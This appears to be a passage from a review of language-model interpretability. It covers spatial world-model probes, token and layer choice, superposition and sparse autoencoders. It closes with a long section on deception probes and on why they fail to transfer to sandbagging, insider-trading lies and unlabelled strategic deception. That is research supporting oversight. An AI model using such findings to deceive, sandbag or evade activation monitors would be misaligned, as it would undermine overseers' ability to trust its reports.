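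Single coordinates of the activation vectors gave a more positive result. None tracked the same cell in all six forms, but 448 tracked the agent's column, 258 its row, and 373 whether it was at the edge of the grid. Another 286 predicted whether the model's chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 in a control that shuffled the coordinates between forms. The lack of coordinates for individual cells is weak evidence that the model doesn't store information about each cell, because a transformer can store a fact along any direction.

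Setting those 286 coordinates to zero lowered the model's success rate with JSON only slightly, from 59 to 55 per cent. When the ones that tracked the agent's position were set to zero, the success rate was 62 per cent. Martorell suggests that features shared by all six forms are a small part of how the model handles space, and that features specific to one form are enough for this task. Removing everything related to the JSON form could not test that idea, because nearly 60 per cent of all coordinates correlated with correct moves in that form, and the model could not produce coherent answers without them.

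Larger Llama models depended less on the written form of the grid when playing, and their internal maps may differ as well. The results of these probes therefore may not generalise to models of other sizes. In particular, probing a 20-billion-parameter open model like GPT-OSS-20B does not show what the strongest models of 2026 contain.

### Spatial relations and positions in ordinary text

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for simpler spatial facts than a whole board, such as objects' positions. It uses both linear and nonlinear probes, because a large gap in their performance would suggest nonlinear storage, and concludes that the representation is linear. However, a probe for "above" or "left" could succeed just by recognising that word if it appears in the sentence.

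This shortcut is less useful when the model has to combine several statements. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chains of facts such as "A is left of B, B is above C" and asked how the first and last objects were related. In other tasks, the models had to track a heading through a series of turns or work out the final position after a list of movements. The best linear probes had an $R^2$ of 0.38 for relative position, 0.46 for final coordinates and about zero for heading. The true figures may be higher, because each probe had only 2,000 training examples.

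These scores had little to do with how well the models answered. Llama 3 8B had one of the best probe scores for relative position in English but got only 4 per cent of those questions right, while Qwen2.5-7B, with nearly the same probe score, got 49 per cent. Because 4 per cent is far below chance on a multiple-choice test, Llama may have worked out the answers but failed to give them in the required form.

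An and colleagues also patched activations from another run into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B during the movement task, which shifted the model's answers towards the position in that run. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy on the heading task by 29 per cent, but this drop is hard to interpret because the model was already close to chance on that task.

Line breaking provides a more precise case, and it comes up constantly during training. Much ordinary text has lines of limited width, so a model that predicts it has to detect when a line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe in an early layer predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The activations follow a curve through about six dimensions, although such a good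 linear fit would normally suggest a single direction for the count. Moving the activations to the point on this curve for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

The same model has features for rows and columns. Gurnee and colleagues gave it written tables and found groups of features that were active on the separators between cells, each for a particular row or column. They didn't test whether the model uses these features, but they are the closest thing to a grid that researchers have found in a general language model reading text. The finding also suggests that a probe for GPT-OSS-20B's map might do better if it predicted row and column separately instead of one label per cell. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probing and patching without looking at features, and made little progress because, in hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model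 doesn't represent cleanly.

### Grids that form in the prompt and go unused

A model can also infer a grid that is not drawn in the prompt. *ICLR* (2025) placed ordinary words at random on a hidden square grid, then walked from neighbour to neighbour and wrote down each word. The prompt contained only that list. The words' positions were unrelated to their usual meanings, so any grid in the activations must come from the prompt.

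*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the experiment on grids of words, the largest at least 5 × 5. As the list grew longer, distances between the words' activations generally came to match distances on the grid, although in some models the match later got worse. But the models often failed to use this grid in a further task that required it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt could get models to use it.

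A language model can therefore use a linearly decodable map under one prompt and leave the same map unused under another. A Sokoban network always plays the same game, and training rewards it for using its map. A general language model can be given many tasks, so a probe's success on one prompt may be weak evidence of how the model will use that information on the next.

### Do images bring back the grid?

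A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. It usually runs a vision transformer on the image and places the resulting patch tokens in front of the text tokens. Each patch has a known position, so one might expect the token for a patch to hold the information about that location.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used linear classifiers to identify each image token's position in the grid. The classifiers did well in the early layers of the vision transformer, but most of the position information was gone by its last layers. Accuracy was also low at the start of the language model, then rose quickly, peaking at layer 12 or 13 in two LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The language model therefore has to rebuild the layout that the image originally supplied. The image corners remained easy to recognise throughout, and the researchers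 think the language model uses them to work out where each row of patches ends.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced where the models store an object's location. They asked about the left-right position of objects in a photograph and copied in activations from a run with the mirror image. Copying the activations at the image patches changed the answer only in early layers. In a narrow band of middle layers, copying only those at the words for the objects was enough to change it. To answer "Is the dog to the left of the cat?", the models apparently attach the dog's location to the word "dog".

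The researchers then isolated this location. They placed pictures of objects at each position $(i,j)$ of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the activations $\phi$ at the object's word. Subtracting the average over all 16 positions removes what the object is and leaves where it is:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \phi(i,j) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'} \phi(i',j').$$

Averaging over many objects gave 16 vectors, which formed a rough grid. Adding the vector for one side of the image and subtracting the vector for the other reversed the model's left-right judgment in about 64 per cent of cases, the median for 11 models. Random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5 per cent. The effect is real but less selective than that of the best box edits in Sokoban.

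*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) fits this account. It suggests that the position code in the vision transformer shapes a direction in the image tokens, which the middle layers of the language model then carry to the answer. Its experiments tested the first part of this chain but not the whole chain.

These results show that receiving an image is different from keeping a spatial correspondence with it. Each image patch has a matching token at first, but by the time the model reasons about the dog, the dog's location is encoded at a word token. A researcher who probed only the patch showing the dog would be probing the wrong token in the later layers.

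Images don't reliably help with grid tasks either. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10 per cent of grid puzzles from text alone and 2.8 per cent when it also received a picture. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) compared language models with versions trained on images and found no clear link between visual training and better reasoning about written grids.

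Some of the difficulty is in getting information from the image into words. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) had versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini copy out pictures of 15 × 15 grids. They scored 34 to 54 F1 points higher when the picture marked cells with text symbols than when it showed filled squares. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) found the same kind of gap inside open models. Probes recovered much more of a coloured grid from the vision transformer alone than the full model could write down, so in those models a wrong answer about a cell is weak evidence that the network never represented it.

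## Where in a language model should a probe look, and for what unit?

Researchers can ask about the cells of a written maze, even if the model stores the answers at unexpected tokens, but ordinary text has no cells. To probe for a fact about a person, they have to choose a layer and a token to read, and nothing in the sentence marks the right ones. Even at the right token, the fact may not have its own activation, because language models seem to store many concepts along overlapping directions.

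### One sentence, seven tokens

A token position is a place in the text, not in the world that the text describes. Most language models can attend only to earlier tokens. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vector at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that settle its meaning come later.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. It fell by up to 60 per cent when they blocked the subject's name, mostly in middle to upper layers, and by 35 to 45 per cent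 when they blocked the other words in earlier layers.

By the time the model uses the name, its last token holds a lot of information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues converted that token's vector into a ranking of words, close to half of the top 50 were words associated with the subject. If the same process applies to the sentence about Curie, its tokens might hold the following:

| Token | Early layers | Later layers |
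|---|---|---|
| Marie | A common first name | Still no surname |
| Curie | The full name | Facts from training, such as physics, Poland and perhaps Warsaw |
| grew, up | A verb | That the sentence is about where Curie grew up |
| in | A preposition | "Warsaw" as the likely next word |
| Warsaw | A city | That Curie grew up there |
| Full stop | The end of a sentence | A summary of the sentence |

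The last row is plausible because *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the full stop.

A probe for Curie's home city could therefore succeed at several tokens, but it would be detecting different things. At "Curie", the model can only be recalling a fact from training, so the probe would find nothing at an invented person's name. At "Warsaw", the probe might be detecting only the word.

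The last token of a name is usually the one that matters most, but there are exceptions. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the decisive token in "Madame de Montesson" was "Madame". The usual pattern is still fairly robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it in LLaDA and Dream, which use context from both sides. LLaDA is the better evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on reading from left to right, because Dream started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right language model.

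### The choice of token changes the result

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let language models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model might reply that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, and carry on from there. Earlier studies had usually probed the end of the question or the end of the answer. Orgad and colleagues also probed "Hartford". In the table, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation:

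| Token probed | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Probing at the exact answer gives a gain of 0.02 to 0.18 over probing at the end of the reply. The researchers first had to locate that answer, which they did with a language model. This works when the concept belongs to a short phrase, but an intention to mislead may have no such phrase.

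Even at the exact answer, a probe can draw on more than one kind of evidence. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers and barely affected it for others. The researchers defined the two groups by whether the prediction changed, so the split is partly built in. But when they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's estimate also shifted substantially in the first group and stayed about the same in the second. The probe may therefore be detecting at least two concepts rather than a single concept of "this answer is wrong".

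Other recent studies give a mixed picture of how much the token matters:

- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a probe for short-term versus long-term choices. Moving it from a line break in the chat format to the last token of the choice raised its accuracy from about 93 to 99.2 per cent. Some of that gain could come from recognising the wording of the choice.
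- In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe at the end of the prompt separated tests from real use in the middle to late layers of five models. In a sixth model, the same probe was near chance in all but the first few layers.
- *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found almost no difference between three tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's. Averaging over the text of the task did worse in the one model where the researchers tried it.

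A researcher can avoid choosing a single token by scoring every token and combining the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules for this, including the mean, the maximum and a weighted average that favours high-scoring tokens. These rules can give very different results. If one token in 500 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 10 but the mean is 0.02. The researcher also can't tell from a combined score which token to edit.

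With 30 layers and 200 tokens, trying every layer at every token means training 6,000 probes. The best probe's score will be partly luck unless the researcher measures it on new data.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) propose choosing tokens without labels. They used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the same written grids as Arghal and colleagues, but read the activations throughout the model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce later. They used it to pick the 20 tokens in each chain of reasoning where direction words such as "left" and "up" got the most weight.

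The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the move the model would make if it had to stop reasoning at a given token. Averaged over the four moves, accuracy was 80 per cent at the selected tokens and 66 per cent at random ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, so the token mattered more than the layer. Tokens with more weight on direction words were still easier to probe after the researchers excluded every written direction word and its neighbours.

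The method only works for concepts that have their own vocabulary, which many subtle concepts may lack. Dimofte and colleagues also didn't edit the activations, and earlier patches to single layers of this model never changed its move.

### Three features in two dimensions

A researcher who knows which layer and token to probe must still find the unit. Researchers often use the word "feature" for a property that a network represents. A layer with two activations can represent only two features at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small networks to show that a layer can learn to represent more features than it has activations, as long as each feature is rarely active.

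Suppose a layer stores three features in two activations, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

| Active features | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
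| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference. When only one feature is active, they are harmless because networks commonly set negative values to zero in the next step. When two features are active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none is active.

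How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If three features are each active on one input in 100, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57 per cent. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important when all five were usually active, four when each was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) adds that features that never occur together are especially well suited to sharing space.

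A single activation is hard to interpret under these conditions. In the example, the first activation is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for either of the others. The second is zero when feature 1 is active alone, when features 2 and 3 are both active, and when no feature is active. Editing is also harder, because adding $f_1$ to strengthen feature 1 lowers the readings for the other two by 0.5 each.

The path channels in Sokoban look far cleaner than this, probably in part because the network's nonlinear step acts on each channel separately. A Sokoban square also involves fewer facts than a passage of text, so the network has less need to pack them together.

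Small convolutional agents may still have superposition. A channel with a convincing label could also respond to something rare that the researchers never saw. In the maze agent that collects keys, the same channels responded to four kinds of object. Elhage and colleagues point to clear curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier, but they note that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Researchers have already applied tools designed for superposition to chess networks, as in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024).

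### How sparse autoencoders look for units

A sparse autoencoder searches for feature directions without labels. It encodes the activations $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, then tries to rebuild them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping the number of active entries small. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 activations, and about 80 to 320 of the features were active at a time.

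Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Someone still has to supply the labels, usually by having a language model describe the passages that activate each feature.

The size of the autoencoder affects which units it finds. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with features for a word's first letter, where the label is easy to check. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several in a larger one. In one autoencoder, for instance, it took two features to detect words that begin with L but only one for N.

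Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature marks words that begin with L and another marks "London". Every "London" should activate both. But training favours fewer active features, so the autoencoder can add the L direction to the London feature and leave the L feature inactive on that word, while rebuilding the activations just as well. The L feature now means "begins with L, except for London", but a researcher who reads the passages that activate it most won't see the exception. Removing the L feature will leave the first letter of "London" in place. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption.

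### Tests against simpler methods

If these features are the model's real units, probes trained on them should work well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They fitted linear probes to small sets of autoencoder features at the last token and compared them with five ordinary methods trained on the original activations. The feature probes performed best on 2.2 per cent of the tasks and brought no average improvement when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

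The choice of token nearly hid this result. When the feature probes could use each feature's highest value across all tokens, their win rate rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell back to 8.7 per cent when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes combine tokens too.

One feature suggests why the probes can fail. It detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its unit was closer to an English phrase than to the concept of a living room.

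*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
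|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Choosing features with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection but didn't help with steering. Poor feature labels must therefore account for much of the detection gap. Detection also seems to have been an easy test, since counting words did almost as well as the best methods. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the autoencoder features. Similarly, some Sokoban probes predicted the agent's moves but had little effect on them.

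Korznikov and colleagues question whether even high scores would show that an autoencoder had found the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations.

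On real language models, autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. An autoencoder can evidently do well on these tests without learning the model's own features.

### What defenders reply

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on bad labels. They matched features to the topic tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting.

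This is good evidence that some features steer well, but weaker evidence that a researcher will find a feature for a concept chosen in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags in each set of posts. The tags may also be easier concepts, since prompting did better on them too.

*Position* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if probes are better at detecting known ones. A probe cannot make such discoveries because it needs a label first. Kantamneni and colleagues offer some support, since a feature that responded to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset. The feature did better than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences, but the probe had also pointed to the errors.

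Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. They want this tested on models trained on board games, where more is known about what the features should be. The results so far are not encouraging. In the chess transformer that Davis and colleagues edited, autoencoder features achieved almost nothing.

### Concepts stored as circles and curves

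All these methods look for single directions, and some concepts don't fit along one. Days of the week are the standard example. No straight line can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday, but a circle can, with day $d$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right).$$

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, moving two days ahead is a rotation of about 103 degrees. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of days and months in language models, and reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to add days and months.

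A linear probe can still detect a single day. Along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Steering is less simple, because pushing further along Tuesday's direction leads off the circle rather than to Wednesday.

Points between two days on the circle might represent something, such as the time of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little sign of this. When they moved the activations around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day barely affected the hour the model predicted,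 while a change of the same size off the circle shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, a probe that classifies into seven states suits the concept better than one that predicts an angle, even though an angle seems the natural unit for a circle.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that the output changed more gradually as they steered from one day towards the next. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they steered in layers close to the output, so the depth of the edit may explain part of the disagreement.

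Bhalla and colleagues think that curved concepts explain many failures of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder often covers a curve with many features, each active on one stretch, some of them overlapping. Two training runs can divide the same curve differently, which would make the features look unstable. Strengthening one feature pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it.

This could well be true of days, dates and temperatures, but it is less convincing for a phrase like "living room", which has no obvious curve. It also can't explain why sparse autoencoders steered worse in *AxBench* than the difference between average activations, because the difference is also a single direction.

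## What can a label be checked against when no simulator defines the concept?

A researcher who has found the right layer, token and unit still needs correctly labelled examples and a way to tell whether an edit worked. In Sokoban, the game supplied both. No program defines deception, so researchers probing for it must decide which answers count as deceptive, and that decision can affect the result more than the choice of where to probe.

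### How researchers label lies

The simplest method is to tell the model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), and later work often calls their detector the Apollo probe. They inserted a factual statement as the model's reply under two system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person, and the label records only which instruction the model received. The researchers left out the end of each statement, so the activations come from words like "The blue whale is the", before the statement is true or false.

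In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, the layer for 2.7 per cent and the choice of tokens for 0.6 per cent. They tried only three layers and five ways of choosing tokens, so a wider search might raise the figures for both.

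Labels can also come from another model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used role-play scenarios in which GPT-4o had marked each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and dropped the ambiguous ones. This gives a cleaner training set but removes the cases where the meaning of "deceptive" is in doubt.

Some labels are based on inconsistency between a model's answers. *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies and honest answers by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes questions on hazardous subjects that a model answers correctly in harmless settings but incorrectly when the user describes a harmful purpose. The wrong answer counts as a lie, so the label depends on the answer key. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked the key using a model without the usual refusals. Its answers differed from the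 key for 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but when the researchers inspected some of the underlying questions by hand, they found a similarly high rate of errors in the key.

A model's answers about itself are not a reliable check on a label. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and similar topics to Llama 3.3 70B, which nobody had trained to have a hidden objective. Four of its answers were false confessions, including its answer to "Do you have a hidden objective?"

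Many truth labels can be checked against an encyclopedia, but a probe trained on them may learn some other difference between the true and false statements. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes misclassified negated versions of statements from the probes' training data. An encyclopedia is not enough to check a label for lying, because that label also depends on what the model believes.

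### A lie detector that needs only the wording

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) analysed another dataset from *Liars' Bench*, in which the model has to report whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. A denial counts as a lie if the model has given the answer elsewhere. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers.

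The usual score is AUROC, the chance of ranking a random lie above a random honest answer (ties count as half, and 0.5 is guessing). A rule that flags every denial of knowledge, without reading any activations, scores

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{125}{139} + 1 - \frac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.916.$$

A probe that scores 0.9 on this dataset may therefore have learned to recognise "I do not know".

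That is roughly what happened to one detector that Al Zami and colleagues built. They had the model play characters who deny what they know, and others who are sincerely ignorant or answer openly. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deniers. The resulting direction flagged 88 per cent of the lies in the dataset, but also 95 per cent of the honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

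To remove the effect of wording, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main role-play directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on these replies. Such scores are not unusual for random directions, 95 per cent of which fell in a range that reached 0.733. Even a random direction can separate two small groups of replies if the questions behind them differ.

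A direction aimed at knowledge worked better. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denials after both. The difference between the two sets' average activations scored 0.793 on the identical replies. A similar direction scored 0.840 on Mistral, where the random range ended at 0.755. It scored barely above the random range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

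Even this result has confounds. The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and a program that read only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time. The topic and form of the question therefore remain possible clues when the wording of the reply is fixed.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be an error in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. When they set the threshold as the method describes, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers in the role-play dataset.

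The scores vary much more when the kind of lie changes. In the table below, the first probe was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the second on the role-play responses that GPT-4o labelled. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 |
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | Sandbagging | 0.518 |
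| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | Pressure to contradict known facts | 0.374 |
| Role-play, Llama 3.1 8B | Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 |
| Role-play, Llama 3.1 8B | Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 |
| Role-play, Llama 3.1 8B | Sandbagging | 0.606 |

The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. The activations probably did contain the relevant information, because when Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. But a probe could score that well within one dataset by detecting either deception or a quirk of that dataset, such as a frequently repeated phrase.

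Yoo and Skapars found signs that their probe had relied on quirks of its training data. They broke the activations down into 100 main directions of variation and searched for a subset that transferred well to other datasets. With 8 to 15 directions, a probe trained on role-play did nearly as well on the other datasets as one trained on them directly. But the search used labelled examples from each target dataset, which a monitor for unknown lies wouldn't have.

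Yoo and Skapars then had a language model pick directions by describing the responses at each extreme and judging which contrasts would generalise. This raised the score for the insider trading report from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score for sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions the original probe relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play data, though Yoo and Skapars infer this from descriptions and did not test it by editing the activations.

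Natarajan and colleagues conclude instead from the poor transfer that deception covers several things and no single probe will detect them all. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset, from a set based on a taxonomy of deception, raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe reached 0.721. The larger gain is partly luck, because they chose the instructions for each dataset by their score on the test itself. Still, some of the matches make sense. For instance, instructions about lying under pressure worked best when the model was under pressure to contradict known facts.

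*Rift* (2026) provides evidence that some deception probes learn more than the style of one dataset. It describes activations by their similarity to 48 shared reference examples, which makes models with different architectures comparable. A probe trained on Qwen could then detect deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal carried over to other prompt formats and languages. But the lies used for both training and testing came from deception templates, so the models may share only a representation of being told to deceive, not one of deceiving on their own initiative.

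Even a detector that usually ranks lies above honest answers may miss too many lies to be useful when false alarms must be rare. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested caught half the lies on any of four models.

### What a valid label would have to establish

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle is the shortage of examples that can be labelled with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an answer deceptive in this sense means making a claim about what the model believes and wants.

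They compare a stick insect, an opossum and a poker player. The stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does, and the opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. To find out, a researcher would need more than a single transcript. They would have to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

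Role-play also makes the label doubtful. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as one would in a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may not have been trying to fool anyone.

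A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt has changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie. In that case, a researcher who used one conversation to establish that Gemini believes it is Gemini, and another to show it saying otherwise, would wrongly label the statement a lie.

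A valid label would therefore need evidence that the model believes otherwise in the conversation where it makes the false statement, and that it is trying to affect what someone else believes. Biologists can usually guess an animal's goal (food, safety or a mate) and work out its belief from its action, but a language model's goal and belief are both uncertain. In ordinary conversation the model's only actions are statements, so when two of them conflict, it is unclear which one reflects its belief.

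Many reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which can help researchers label deception. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, few people will dispute the label. But a researcher who relies on written reasoning will mark every unwritten deception as honest, so a detector that responds only to written scheming would look perfect when tested against those labels.

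How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a strong hope, that they will support, with 95 per cent confidence, claims about a model's beliefs, such as that it "does not believe it has goal G". A detector of general misbehaviour could fulfil the weak hope even if half of what it flags isn't lying, but fulfilling the strong hope requires labels that track belief.

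### Why an honesty edit is hard to judge

We can predict the one shortest path a maze agent should take after we move its goal, but not the particular text a language model should write after we add "honesty" to it. Suppose the model is playing a car dealer instructed to hide a faulty gearbox. After the edit, it might admit the fault, advise the buyer to have the car inspected, decline to discuss the gearbox, or reveal its instructions. All four responses are arguably more honest than before, but they share hardly any words.

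Researchers usually deal with this by choosing one consequence to measure. Al Zami and colleagues used 27 scenarios in which the model knows an unfavourable fact and has a reason to hide it. At every token, they added a role-play direction $\hat v$ to the activations $h$ in the middle layer, in proportion to their length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat v.$$

An AI assistant scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for disclosing the fact, without knowing which answers came from edited runs. With $c = 0.3$, pushing towards deception lowered the average score from 0.48 to 0.20, while pushing along two random directions had no such effect.

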